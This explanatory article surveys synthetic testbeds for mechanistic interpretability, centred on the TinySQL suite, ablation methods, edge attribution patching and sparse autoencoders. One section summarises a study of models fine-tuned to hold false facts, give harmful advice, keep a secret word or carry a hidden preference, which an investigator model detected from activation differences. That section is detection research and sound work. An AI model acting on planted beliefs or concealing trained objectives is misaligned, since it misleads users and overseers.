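# Synthetic task suites for interpretability research: testbeds between toy models and large language models

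## Why interpretability researchers build their own tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine a trained network's weights and its activations (the values its units take while it processes an input) and try to work out the algorithm the network runs, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. One of their tools is the synthetic task suite, a set of artificial problems that a program generates from explicit rules, usually at several levels of difficulty. The tasks, the data and the models trained on them form a testbed, on which researchers can try interpretability methods under controlled conditions.

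Researchers build testbeds because explanations of large language models are very hard to check. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, the company's researchers concede that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. So when someone proposes an explanation of how a model answers a certain kind of question, there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanations that only sound plausible from those that are faithful to the network's computation. Telling them apart requires a test, and the test itself needs checking. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that a test of explanations is valid only if it separates true ones from false ones in practice, and that nobody has the true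 explanations for the models people care about.

Toy models, which are very small networks trained on one narrow task, have the opposite problem. With patience, a researcher can often work out the whole mechanism, but it may not resemble anything in a large model. Even so, most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that different methods come with incompatible metrics and that many of their inventors never adequately compare them with simple baselines such as random activations.

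Two of the largest teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. This probably makes it more urgent to check interpretations. Lindsey describes investigations of real incidents that often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator with a plausible but false interpretation would fix the wrong thing.

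### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing them that suits interpretability work. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. A series of layers follows, each with two parts:

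- The attention part contains several heads that operate in parallel. A head moves information from the residual stream of one token to that of another.
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's stream separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result and multiplies by a second matrix.

Heads and MLPs take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last state of the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

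Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of single components. One head's contribution to a later head's input is a connection, or edge, which the researcher can alter without altering the rest of the model. A circuit is the subset of components and edges that carries out a given task.

The logit lens, one of the simplest tools in the field, uses the same property. The researcher applies the unembedding to the partial sum in the stream after a middle layer and looks at which next tokens score highest. If the right answer first ranks top after layer 10 of 24, the model has probably determined it by then. The result is approximate, because training doesn't force the middle layers to store information in the directions that the unembedding reads.

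### Testing a circuit by intervention

A small model might be trained to classify strings of brackets as complete or incomplete, where a complete string has every opening bracket matched. For example, "(())" is complete, while "((()" is incomplete because two brackets are still open. A researcher might suspect that one attention head carries the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

An ablation replaces the head's output with something uninformative and measures how far accuracy falls. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. Gupta and colleagues observe that the choice affects the result. The later layers may never normally receive a zero, so accuracy can fall because the value is unusual, even if the head carried no useful information.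 An average over many depths may happen to resemble the output for one particular depth. Resampling keeps the value realistic but brings in information from the other input.

An interchange intervention is a more specific test than an ablation. The researcher runs the model on "(())" but sets the head's output to the value it takes on "((()". If the head carries the depth, the answer should switch from yes to no. Gupta and colleagues write IntInv(M, base, source, V) for the output of model M on the input *base* when the variable V has the value it would have on the input *source*. They treat interchange interventions and resample ablation as the same operation, and mechanically they are. But in an interchange intervention the researcher predicts the new answer beforehand, whereas an ablation may show only that the model's behavior was disrupted.

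The same operations can test a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the model still does the task. Gupta and colleagues use the term faithfulness for a circuit's ability to preserve the model's task performance under this ablation. The task accuracy that remains is the recovered accuracy.

Finding the circuit in the first place is expensive, since an exact test needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, judged such testing too costly even on GPT-2 small, a modest language model from 2019. Their alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the importance of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It needs a clean input, a corrupted version of it, and a metric L such as the logit of the right answer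 minus the logit of a wrong one. The score of an edge with activation e is

ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient comes from the clean run. Two invented edges show the arithmetic:

- Edge A goes from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and has gradient (0.5, −3), so its score is (−2)(0.5) + (0)(−3) = −1.0.
- Edge B goes from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.2) and has gradient (2, 1), so its score is (0.1)(2) + (0.2)(1) = 0.4.

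Edge A ranks higher because the ranking uses the absolute value of each score. The researcher sorts all the edges this way and keeps the top k as the circuit.

EAP uses a linear approximation of a nonlinear effect, and the error can be large. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact measurements and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with EAP overestimating effects by a factor of about two. The method also fails wherever the gradient is zero. For example, when L measures how far the altered model's output has drifted from the original output, every edge scores zero because the unaltered model is at the minimum of L. A later variant, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, integrates the gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

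Despite these errors, EAP recovered circuits better on average than the slower method it was meant to replace. However, Syed and colleagues judged both methods against circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect and exist only for tasks that somebody already understands.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A circuit consists of the parts of the model that perform the task. To know what those parts pass to one another, researchers also need to identify the features, which are the properties of the input that the model represents internally. They usually treat a feature as a direction in the activations. In the bracket model, one direction might represent depth, with the activation moving further along it as more brackets open.

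Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes a model harder to interpret than if every neuron stood for one feature. The usual explanation is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any further features must overlap with others.

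For example, a network could represent three features in a plane by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with value 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear step that turns negative numbers into zero then recovers the right values exactly. If two features are present with value 1, each reads 0.5, and if all three are, they cancel out and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examined whether networks learn such arrangements by training small ones to compress a vector of n artificial features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover it. With sparse features and a nonlinear step, the trained networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

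Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this packing in real models. An encoder E turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z = E(x), most of them zero, and a decoder D rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions. Each entry of z is a latent. A common form of the training loss is

‖x − D(z)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the other term penalises having many active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents. For the three features in the plane, an ideal SAE would have three latents, one per direction.

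Gupta and colleagues point out that SAE latents in general may be readable and reconstruct the activations well without being the variables that the network computes with. There is also some dispute about whether superposition is the right diagnosis. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, revisits InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence, including a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that the architecture is at fault and that weak tools make the problem worse. On this account, ordinary architectural improvements make 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easily interpretable, with no change in size or training data. But "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and there is no list of an image model's true features to check it against.

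### Four kinds of ground truth

Ground truth here means whatever the builder of a testbed knows for certain because of how they built it. Testbeds differ considerably in how much they provide. The table lists the four kinds of ground truth, with the bracket model as the example.

| What the builder knows | How the builder knows it | In the bracket model | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|---|
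| The correct output | A program computes the answer | After "((()", the answer is no | Whether the model solves the task |
| The hidden variables of the data | The generator keeps track of them | The depth is 2 | Whether the activations contain the variable, and whether the model uses it |
| The model's circuit | The builder made the model follow a chosen algorithm | A particular head carries the depth | Whether a method finds the right components |
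| The features | The builder chose the directions and composed the activations from them | A particular direction stands for depth | Whether an SAE recovers the right directions |

Tasks that offer more certainty are generally less realistic. A program can compute correct outputs for any model, including one trained in the ordinary way. But to know the circuit, the builder has to intervene in how the model is made, and the result may look unnatural. For instance, Gupta and colleagues note that transformers that the tool Tracr compiles directly from a written program consist mostly of zeros and have no features in superposition. To know every feature, the builder may have to generate the activations artificially instead of taking them from a trained language model.

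### Knowing the rule does not reveal the algorithm

Someone who knows the rule behind a task may still not know what a successful model computes. A pair of challenges from Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, provides a clear example. Casper trained two small networks, each on labels from a secret function, and invited others to recover the functions from the networks. Casper later published both functions in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

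One network classified images of handwritten digits. The secret function compared each image with a fixed reference image and assigned label 1 if the two were very similar or very different, and label 0 if they were in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had units that detected the reference image and others that detected its opposite, which amounts to the rule itself. (Casper had published the reference image as a hint, and one other person found the rule from it merely by trying inputs, without looking inside the network at all.)

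The other network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 112. Its secret function keeps a running total, which starts at zero:

- It adds 3 if x² < 200√y.
- It subtracts 2 if y² < 600√x.
- It rounds x^1.5 down, takes the remainder after division by 8, subtracts 5 from that, and adds the result.
- It adds 5.5 if y < 133 − x and the total is below −3.

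The label is 1 if the total ends at zero or above. For x = y = 4, the running total is 3, 1, −4, and then 1.5, so the label is 1.

The transformer labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly, but in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of these formulas inside it. When they froze the attention pattern at its average, 92.7% of the labels were still correct, so attention contributed little. With attention frozen, the residual stream is the sum of one learned vector for x and one for y, and only two directions of that sum mattered much. The model gives label 1 when the values along both directions pass a threshold, and the MLP mainly combines the two conditions. To test this explanation, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn resampled every activation they considered irrelevant under it, and the full model kept about 94% of its performance.

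The model had mostly learned a compressed memory of the picture that the labels form when plotted on a grid. Four lists of 114 numbers reproduce at least 91.5% of that picture. The pair argued that nobody could feasibly recover the original function from such a model, and Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He took it as evidence that networks often interpolate between examples where researchers expect a neat program. Testbed builders therefore cannot treat the rule behind the data as the ground truth for a circuit, even when the model is nearly always right. Networks can also learn different procedures from the same rule. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) observed this in networks trained on modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza*, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds one abstract algorithm underlying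 both procedures.

### The dispute over toy problems

Researchers have disagreed for years about how much effort such small problems deserve. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers, because they hoped to find simple patterns that would also apply to larger models. Neel Nanda, a coauthor, later released a dozen language models of one to four layers. He argued that circuits that recur in large models are easier to spot first in small ones. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. He also argued that researchers can use small models to learn which concepts and techniques are useful. Nanda admitted that some techniques that work well on toy models work less well on real ones, and he called his belief that enough would carry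 over a personal guess.

Casper was much more critical of this, arguing that too much of the field's progress came from "streetlight interpretability", work on models and tasks that researchers had picked because they were easy to explain. This is a serious objection because someone who studies a network on a task with an obvious solution starts out with the right hypothesis, and coming up with the hypothesis may well be the hardest part of explaining a large model. Casper designed the two challenges so that the people solving them could not choose the task, but still considered both "completely toy" and wanted future benchmarks not to be toy problems.

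A reader who commented on Casper's post defended toy problems because more people can work on them, they take few resources to try, and they isolate one difficulty at a time. The commenter argued that a new method is usually too immature to justify a resource-intensive trial on a large model, so researchers could first use a standard set of toy problems to identify which methods deserve further work. They can discard methods that later fail to scale.

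The two positions are closer than they look, because Casper objects partly to hand-picked problems and partly to their size. A fixed public set of problems removes much of the hand-picking, since the inventor of a method no longer chooses what to test it on (though whoever built the set still does), but it doesn't address size. Screening methods on small problems is useful only if the methods that do well there also tend to do well on large models, and neither side offered measurements of whether they do.

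Researchers still use toy problems. In Bau Lab's monthly series *Mech Interp Puzzles*, entrants reverse-engineer small networks that count the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten or find the largest number in a list. Other researchers have looked for tasks of intermediate difficulty. For example, *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between studying circuits in toy tasks and studying features in large models, and proposes to fill it with the task of translating plain English requests into database queries.

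## How a graded task suite is designed and generated

To build a graded task suite, researchers have to choose a task, find ways to make it harder in steps, write a program that generates examples, and train models on them. Some suites use bracket strings, grammars or short Python programs. TinySQL, a suite of database queries, is a useful example because Harrasse and colleagues published the generator's settings and some of the mistakes they found in early versions of the data.

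SQL is the standard language for retrieving information from databases, which keep data in tables with named columns, or fields. A table's schema gives its name, its fields and the type of data in each field. In TinySQL, a model receives a request in English and a schema, and has to write the matching query. For "Show me the salary from employees", the correct query is `SELECT salary FROM employees`.

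### Why database queries

Harrasse and colleagues wanted a task with strict rules that still requires some understanding of English. SQL queries have a fixed order of clauses, and many English phrases translate into SQL in a regular way. For example, "how many" translates to COUNT, and "highest" to descending order. They also argue that each request has a single right answer, unlike most requests for computer code. This holds for TinySQL because its generator always writes queries in the same form, but in SQL generally, different queries can return the same result.

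Large collections of requests and queries already existed. The best known are WikiSQL, with about 80,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia, and Spider, whose questions often involve several tables. Harrasse and colleagues judged both too complex and noisy for rigorous interpretability work.

*LLMSQL* (Pihulski, Charchut et al., 2025), an audit of WikiSQL, supports the complaint about noise. It found that 49.25% of WikiSQL's queries return nothing when run, mostly because of mismatched capital letters. In one example, the question contains "butler CC (ks)" while the query searches for "Butler CC (KS)". A researcher tracing how a model copies a name from the question into the query would find no exact match to copy. Some queries also have logical errors. One question asks how many people attended certain games, but the reference query counts the attendance figures instead of adding them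 up.

The evidence against the original Spider is weaker. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) reports wrong reference queries for only about 0.7% of the examples in Spider's development set, such as a request for airlines with at least 10 flights whose reference query returns only those with more than 10. Scoring errors were more common. Because Spider has one reference query per question, about 4.8% of predictions were correct but marked wrong, and a flaw in the matching program counted another 3 to 4% as exact matches when they were not. Newer collections have far more annotation errors. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) cites an audit that found them in 52% of the development set of BIRD, a popular successor to Spider, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*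 (2026) reports widespread errors in Spider 2.0-Snow.

Errors of a few per cent matter in interpretability because a researcher may need to distinguish a circuit that recovers 85% of the answers from one that recovers 90%. But control over the examples is probably the stronger reason to build a new suite. Spider's examples differ in many ways at once, so a researcher can't easily change one feature of the task and see how the model's mechanism changes.

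### Two axes of difficulty

TinySQL varies the complexity of the query separately from the wording of the request. There are five command levels:

- Level 1 selects fields from a table (SELECT and FROM).
- Level 2 adds sorting (ORDER BY).
- Level 3 adds aggregation, which means computing a count, sum, average, minimum or maximum.
- Level 4 adds conditions that rows must meet (WHERE).
- Level 5 combines two tables (JOIN).

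The wording of the request comes in three versions. The first uses the exact table and field names from the schema. The second uses synonyms, so it may use "earnings" where the schema has `salary`. For the third, a language model writes the request freely in natural phrasing.

Five levels and three wordings would give fifteen combinations, of which nine exist:

| Level | Exact names | Synonyms | Natural phrasing |
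|---|---|---|---|
| 1: SELECT | yes | yes | yes |
| 2: ORDER BY | yes | yes | no |
| 3: aggregation | yes | yes | no |
| 4: WHERE | no | yes | no |
| 5: JOIN | no | yes | no |

Harrasse and colleagues used natural phrasing only at level 1 because they found it hard to ensure the quality of the data. A researcher can compare exact names with synonyms on the first three levels, but can't measure how much synonyms add to the difficulty of a JOIN, because the suite has no JOIN tasks with synonyms.

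The next table shows an invented request, written in the generator's style, at each of the five levels. The last two rows use "staff" for `employees` and "earnings" for `salary` because those levels exist only in versions with synonyms.

| Level | Request | Query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show me the department and salary from employees | `SELECT department, salary FROM employees` |
| 2 | Show me the department and salary from employees ordered by department in ascending order | `SELECT department, salary FROM employees ORDER BY department ASC` |
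| 3 | Show me the department and average salary from employees ordered by department in ascending order | `SELECT department, AVG(salary) AS AVG_salary FROM employees ORDER BY department ASC` |
| 4 | Show me the department and earnings from staff where earnings is greater than 50000 ordered by department in ascending order | `SELECT department, salary FROM employees WHERE salary > 50000 ORDER BY department ASC` |
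| 5 | Show me the department and earnings from staff join with offices on office_id equals site_id ordered by department in ascending order | `SELECT department, salary FROM employees JOIN offices ON employees.office_id = offices.site_id ORDER BY department ASC` |

The sample entries that Harrasse and colleagues print for level 3 of TinySQL omit the GROUP BY clause, which standard SQL requires when a query mixes an average with a plain field (a shorter illustration in their main text includes it). The generator also matches the two tables of a JOIN by data type rather than meaning, so one printed entry joins `like_id` to `user_id`. Researchers can still study how a model produces the expected text, but "correct" in TinySQL means agreement with the generator's rule, and a real database might reject the query or return meaningless results.

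The levels are also less cumulative than they look. The team describes level 4 as extending level 3, but the printed entries for levels 4 and 5 select seven and ten fields and aggregate none of them. If that is typical, level 4 adds one operation to level 3 but drops aggregation. Queries also get longer, from an average of about 16 tokens at level 1 to 62 at level 5 in the synonym versions, so comparing levels also means comparing short outputs with long ones.

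### How the generator makes an example

For the versions with exact names and synonyms, an ordinary program does all the work:

1. It invents a table. It picks one of 200 common table names and between 2 and 12 fields from a pool of 300, with suitable data types. Some fields appear only where they make sense, so `salary` turns up only in tables about employment.
2. It writes the query. It selects anywhere from one field to all of them. At level 2 it adds an ORDER BY clause to 90% of queries and chooses the sorting fields and directions at random. At level 3 it applies an aggregate to numeric fields with a probability of 85%. At level 4 it adds a WHERE clause with one to three conditions to 80% of queries. At level 5 it adds a JOIN if the two tables have fields of the same type.
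3. It turns the query into English with one of 50 templates, such as "Show me X from Y" or "From Y, get me X ordered by Z", and has another 20 phrase patterns for aggregates. In the synonym versions it replaces 80% of table names and 50% of field names.
4. An automatic scorer checks whether the clauses are in the right places, the field names match, and the aggregation and sorting are right. It gives partial credit, so a researcher can see which part of a model's output failed.

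Because clauses are included with set probabilities, a query may not contain every clause its level allows. A tenth of level 2 queries have no ORDER BY clause, so they are effectively level 1 queries, and 27% of the training examples at level 5 have no JOIN. Anyone looking for the circuit behind a particular clause should first filter out the examples that lack it.

For the naturally phrased version, Harrasse and colleagues gave Gretel's Data Designer, a commercial data-generation tool, lists of about 100 table names and 60 opening phrases. Language models then wrote the fields, schema, request and query, and a validator checked the query's syntax and its fit with the schema. No fixed rule connects the request to the query, so the output is no longer guaranteed to be correct. A query can pass every check and still answer a slightly different question. More realistic data usually has this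 problem, which may be why the team had trouble with quality above level 1.

Each of the nine versions has 100,000 examples, split into 76.5% for training, 13.5% for validation and 10% for testing. No example appears in more than one part, but all parts draw on the same names and templates. If the program picks table names evenly, each name occurs in about 380 training examples. A high test score therefore shows that a model handles new combinations of familiar words, but not that it could cope with an unfamiliar table or that it works out a synonym from its meaning. It may have memorised that "recent message" goes with `last_message` after seeing enough examples that pair them.

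Harrasse and colleagues also compared their requests with those of older collections and concluded that TinySQL's English is harder. On a scale where lower scores mean harder reading, its synonym versions score between 26 and 46, against 89 for Spider. They also contain about twice the share of rare words. But readability formulas depend on syllable counts and sentence length, and a TinySQL request can be a single sentence that lists ten field names, so the scores probably reflect those lists more than subtle language.

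### Clean and corrupted prompts

A generator can supply any number of clean and corrupted prompts for edge attribution patching, because the role of each word in a prompt is known. Each TinySQL prompt consists of an instruction, a context that holds the schema, and a response. In one example, the instruction is to get the type and date from the orders table, the context defines a table `orders` with the fields `type` and `date`, and the response is `SELECT type, date FROM orders`.

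Harrasse and colleagues make a corrupted copy of a prompt by replacing one item with a random word and leaving the rest unchanged. Level 1 has four such items: the table name in the instruction, a field name in the instruction, the table name in the schema and a field name in the schema. Level 2 adds the sorting field and the sorting direction, and level 3 adds the aggregated field and the word that signals the aggregate. They usually change a single token, so every other word stays at the same position in both prompts. They made 15 batches of 100 pairs for each item.

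Suppose the corrupted copy has "bridge" in place of `orders` in the schema. After the word FROM, the clean prompt should lead the model to write "orders". Let ℓ be the logit difference between "orders" and a wrong token. To test an edge, the researcher runs the clean prompt but gives that edge its activation from the corrupted prompt, and then computes

L = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupted) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupted)

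If ℓ is 5 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching an edge lowers ℓ from 5 to −1, then L = (−1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25. The edge evidently carries much of the information about the table name. Patching an edge that doesn't matter leaves ℓ near 5 and L near 1.

### A shortcut and how the builders blocked it

Corrupted prompts can also be used to check the suite itself. When the instruction uses exact names, each field name appears in both the instruction and the schema, so a model could copy it from either. Harrasse and colleagues put one table name in the instruction and a different one in the schema, did the same with field names, and looked at which name the model wrote. They ran this test on their smallest model, trained on level 1.

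The model took table names from the schema and field names from the instruction. In the first version of their paper, Harrasse and colleagues add that it did so consistently, even though the other source gave a conflicting name. So it had learned to copy field names from the instruction instead of looking them up in the schema, and copying works perfectly as long as the names in both are identical. A researcher who took the high test score as proof of a lookup could have spent weeks searching for a mechanism the model didn't have.

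The synonym versions partly prevent copying. If the request says "earnings", the model can't get `salary` by copying and has to connect the two words. But the generator replaces only half of the field names with synonyms. If it decides separately for each field, copying still gives the right fields in half of the requests for one field and in one of sixteen requests for four. Repeating the conflict test on a synonym model is the only way to find out whether it still copies when it can.

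The first version of the paper also describes a simpler problem with line breaks, which the original data included to make queries easier to read. The models came to depend on these breaks when processing field names and did badly on queries with a different layout, so the team removed the breaks.

Test accuracy could not have revealed either shortcut, because the test examples came from the same generator and had the same regularities. A builder therefore has to identify the places from which a model could read the answer and, for each one, create examples in which it gives a different answer from the others. The builder should do the same for harmless features such as layout, word order and position. These checks can find only the shortcuts that somebody thinks of. Interpretability methods can help to find others, and Harrasse and colleagues present this as one use of such methods. Models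 with well-documented shortcuts are worth keeping as test cases for new methods, because the builder already knows something specific that the method should find.

### Three model sizes

Harrasse and colleagues did not train their models from nothing. They fine-tuned three existing ones, which means that they continued the training of finished models on TinySQL examples:

- The smallest has 33 million parameters, 2 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. It comes from Eldan and Li (2023), who showed in *TinyStories* that very small models can write fluent, coherent stories if they learn from simple synthetic ones.
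- Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 500 million parameters, 24 layers and 14 heads per layer.
- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from Meta, has about a billion parameters, 16 layers and 32 heads per layer.

Each fine-tuning run made one pass through the 76,500 training examples of a single version, which took an hour or two. The team trained the smallest base model on eight versions (all but the naturally phrased one) and each of the other two on the six versions of levels 1 to 3, producing 20 trained models, or checkpoints.

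The table shows how often the 18 checkpoints for the first three levels reproduced the expected query exactly.

| Base model | Level 1, exact names | Level 1, synonyms | Level 2, exact names | Level 2, synonyms | Level 3, exact names | Level 3, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33M | 98.8% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 92.0% | 94.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
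| Llama-3.2, 1B | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The smallest model does worst on level 3 with synonyms, but part of the drop may come from the longer queries, because one wrong token makes an exact match fail. At level 1 with synonyms, its 93% score on queries of about 16 tokens corresponds to roughly 99.6% accuracy per token. That accuracy would give about 83% on the 42-token queries of level 3, slightly below the model's actual 85.6%. This estimate is rough because it treats errors as independent and uses token counts from Llama's tokenizer. Still, the lower score on level 3 is only weak evidence that aggregation is harder for the model than selection.

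The main text agrees with these figures, reporting over 85% for the smallest model on level 3 with synonyms. Another appendix table reports 63% for the same model on level 3. Both tables appear in the first version and the published one. The lower figure comes from a "working note on over-training" that doesn't explain how its SQL scores were calculated. More lenient marking can't explain the gap, because it would raise the fine-tuned models' scores. The note may describe earlier checkpoints, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The exact-match table is the better source because it defines its measure, lists each of the 18 checkpoints for levels 1 to 3 separately, and matches the main text.

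The working note contains the only figures on how much general ability the models kept after fine-tuning. The smallest model's storytelling score fell from 95% to 92% after level 1 and to 85% after level 3. On general tasks, Qwen fell from 92% to 79% after level 3, and Llama from 91% to 84%. Given the doubts about the note's other column, the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size.

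### Size changes together with other things

TinySQL's three models differ in much more than size, so comparing them can't cleanly show how mechanisms change as models grow. The smallest was pretrained only on simple stories, while the other two were pretrained on huge collections of text and then instruction-tuned. Depth also doesn't consistently increase with size, since the 0.5B model has more layers than the 1B model.

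In TinySQL, the form of attention also changes between the smallest model and the larger ones. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, and values determine what it takes from them. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, which saves memory. The smallest model, from TinyStories, uses the ordinary form, and the larger ones, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, use the grouped form.

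There is some evidence that this matters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which have ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, including the 0.5B size. The tasks were working out who received an object in a sentence, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts. Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the performance. On repeated sequences, Pythia-1.4B needed 22 ablations and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 6. On a shared set of facts, they needed 50 and 1. Size had no such consistent effect. On those facts, the three Pythia models needed 135, 50 and 93 ablations from smallest to largest, while every Qwen model needed one. Venkatesh concluded that the form of attention predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than size does.

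The counting method may exaggerate the difference. When heads share their values, switching off one shared set disrupts every head in the group, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Six such ablations could therefore affect 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia. Venkatesh also acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Even so, the study is a good reason not to attribute every difference among TinySQL's three base models to size.

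### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

All 20 TinySQL checkpoints also started as general models of some kind and were then trained only on database queries, for tens of thousands of examples, which could make them unusual. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) investigates how this kind of training affects a model's activations.

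They examined 33 fine-tuned models built on seven bases of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six had learned to play a game with a secret word, and one had acquired a liking for cats from sequences of numbers. For each model, the team ran both the base and the fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They then calculated the average difference between the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

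δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

When the team translated δ into tokens with a relative of the logit lens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, even though δ came from text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. When they added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model was writing, its output came to resemble the fine-tuning data.

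To measure how much this reveals, the researchers asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained for. Given the translated tokens, samples of the altered text and five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose of 91% of them. Without the tokens and samples, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. For finer details, the rates were 30% with the tokens and samples and 1% without them. Another language model graded the answers, and the results changed little when the researchers used a different grader.

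Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation. For example, if δ points along the first axis, a base activation of (0.2, 0.7) and a fine-tuned activation of (1.5, 0.9) give (0.2, 0.9). The replacement made all three models worse on their fine-tuning data, as expected if they had overfit. On ordinary text, two of them improved. The third became slightly worse, but replacing activations along other directions harmed it about as much.

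The traces depend on how narrow the training is. Broad chat training left few or none. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples. At equal amounts, the GPT-5 investigator largely failed. However, mixing also made some models learn their false facts less well, particularly Llama-3.2-1B.

The study did not include TinySQL, but TinySQL's data fit the description closely because every example has the same layout and ends in a SQL query. Its checkpoints probably carry a constant "SQL" signal that a broadly trained model would lack. How much this matters depends on the method. In edge attribution patching, the signal is present in both the clean and the corrupted prompt and mostly cancels out. A sparse autoencoder could devote latents to it, and they would look important because they are always active. Zero ablation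 would remove a head's contribution to the signal along with whatever else the head does, while mean ablation would leave that contribution in place. A future version of the suite could reduce the problem by mixing ordinary text into the training data, which might also help preserve general ability.

### Memorised facts, noise and stories

TinySQL puts everything the model needs into the prompt, apart from the meanings of words. *LoLaMeMe* (Desai, Guo and Sengamedu, 2024) is designed to require memory as well. Its examples are short programs of arithmetic statements, and the model has to predict what each program prints. A program might set a = 2, then c = a + X, then e = c × Y, and print e. The values of X and Y appear in the training data but not in the test prompt. If the model has memorised that X is 3 and Y is 4, it can work out that c is 5 and e is 20.

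The suite has further complications that imitate natural language. Every variable has a hidden type that depends on the first letter of its name, and certain combinations of types change how the program calculates. Some statements are noise and don't affect the result. The suite also has two notations for the same operations, which the test data can mix. All these settings are adjustable, and an interpreter computes the right answer.

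Desai and colleagues used the suite to compare architectures, and trained every model from random starting weights. On programs with memorised values, GPT-2 answered 0.7% correctly, Hyena, which uses convolutions in place of attention, answered 14%, and the best hybrid of the two answered 36%. With 40 million training examples and no memorised values, the scores rose to 19% for GPT-2, 67% for Hyena and 68% for the best hybrid. These results are much less useful for interpretability than for comparing architectures, because a model that gets 0.7% right has no working mechanism for the task to reverse-engineer. An advantage of TinySQL's easier tasks is that even a two-layer model can do them.

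Training from scratch solves one of TinySQL's problems, because the builder can change the model's size while keeping the data the same. For *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write about 2 million short stories in English and another 2 million in Japanese, then trained five models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters on the English stories. All five share a tokenizer and training data, and differ mainly in depth, width and number of heads. Each takes at most 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

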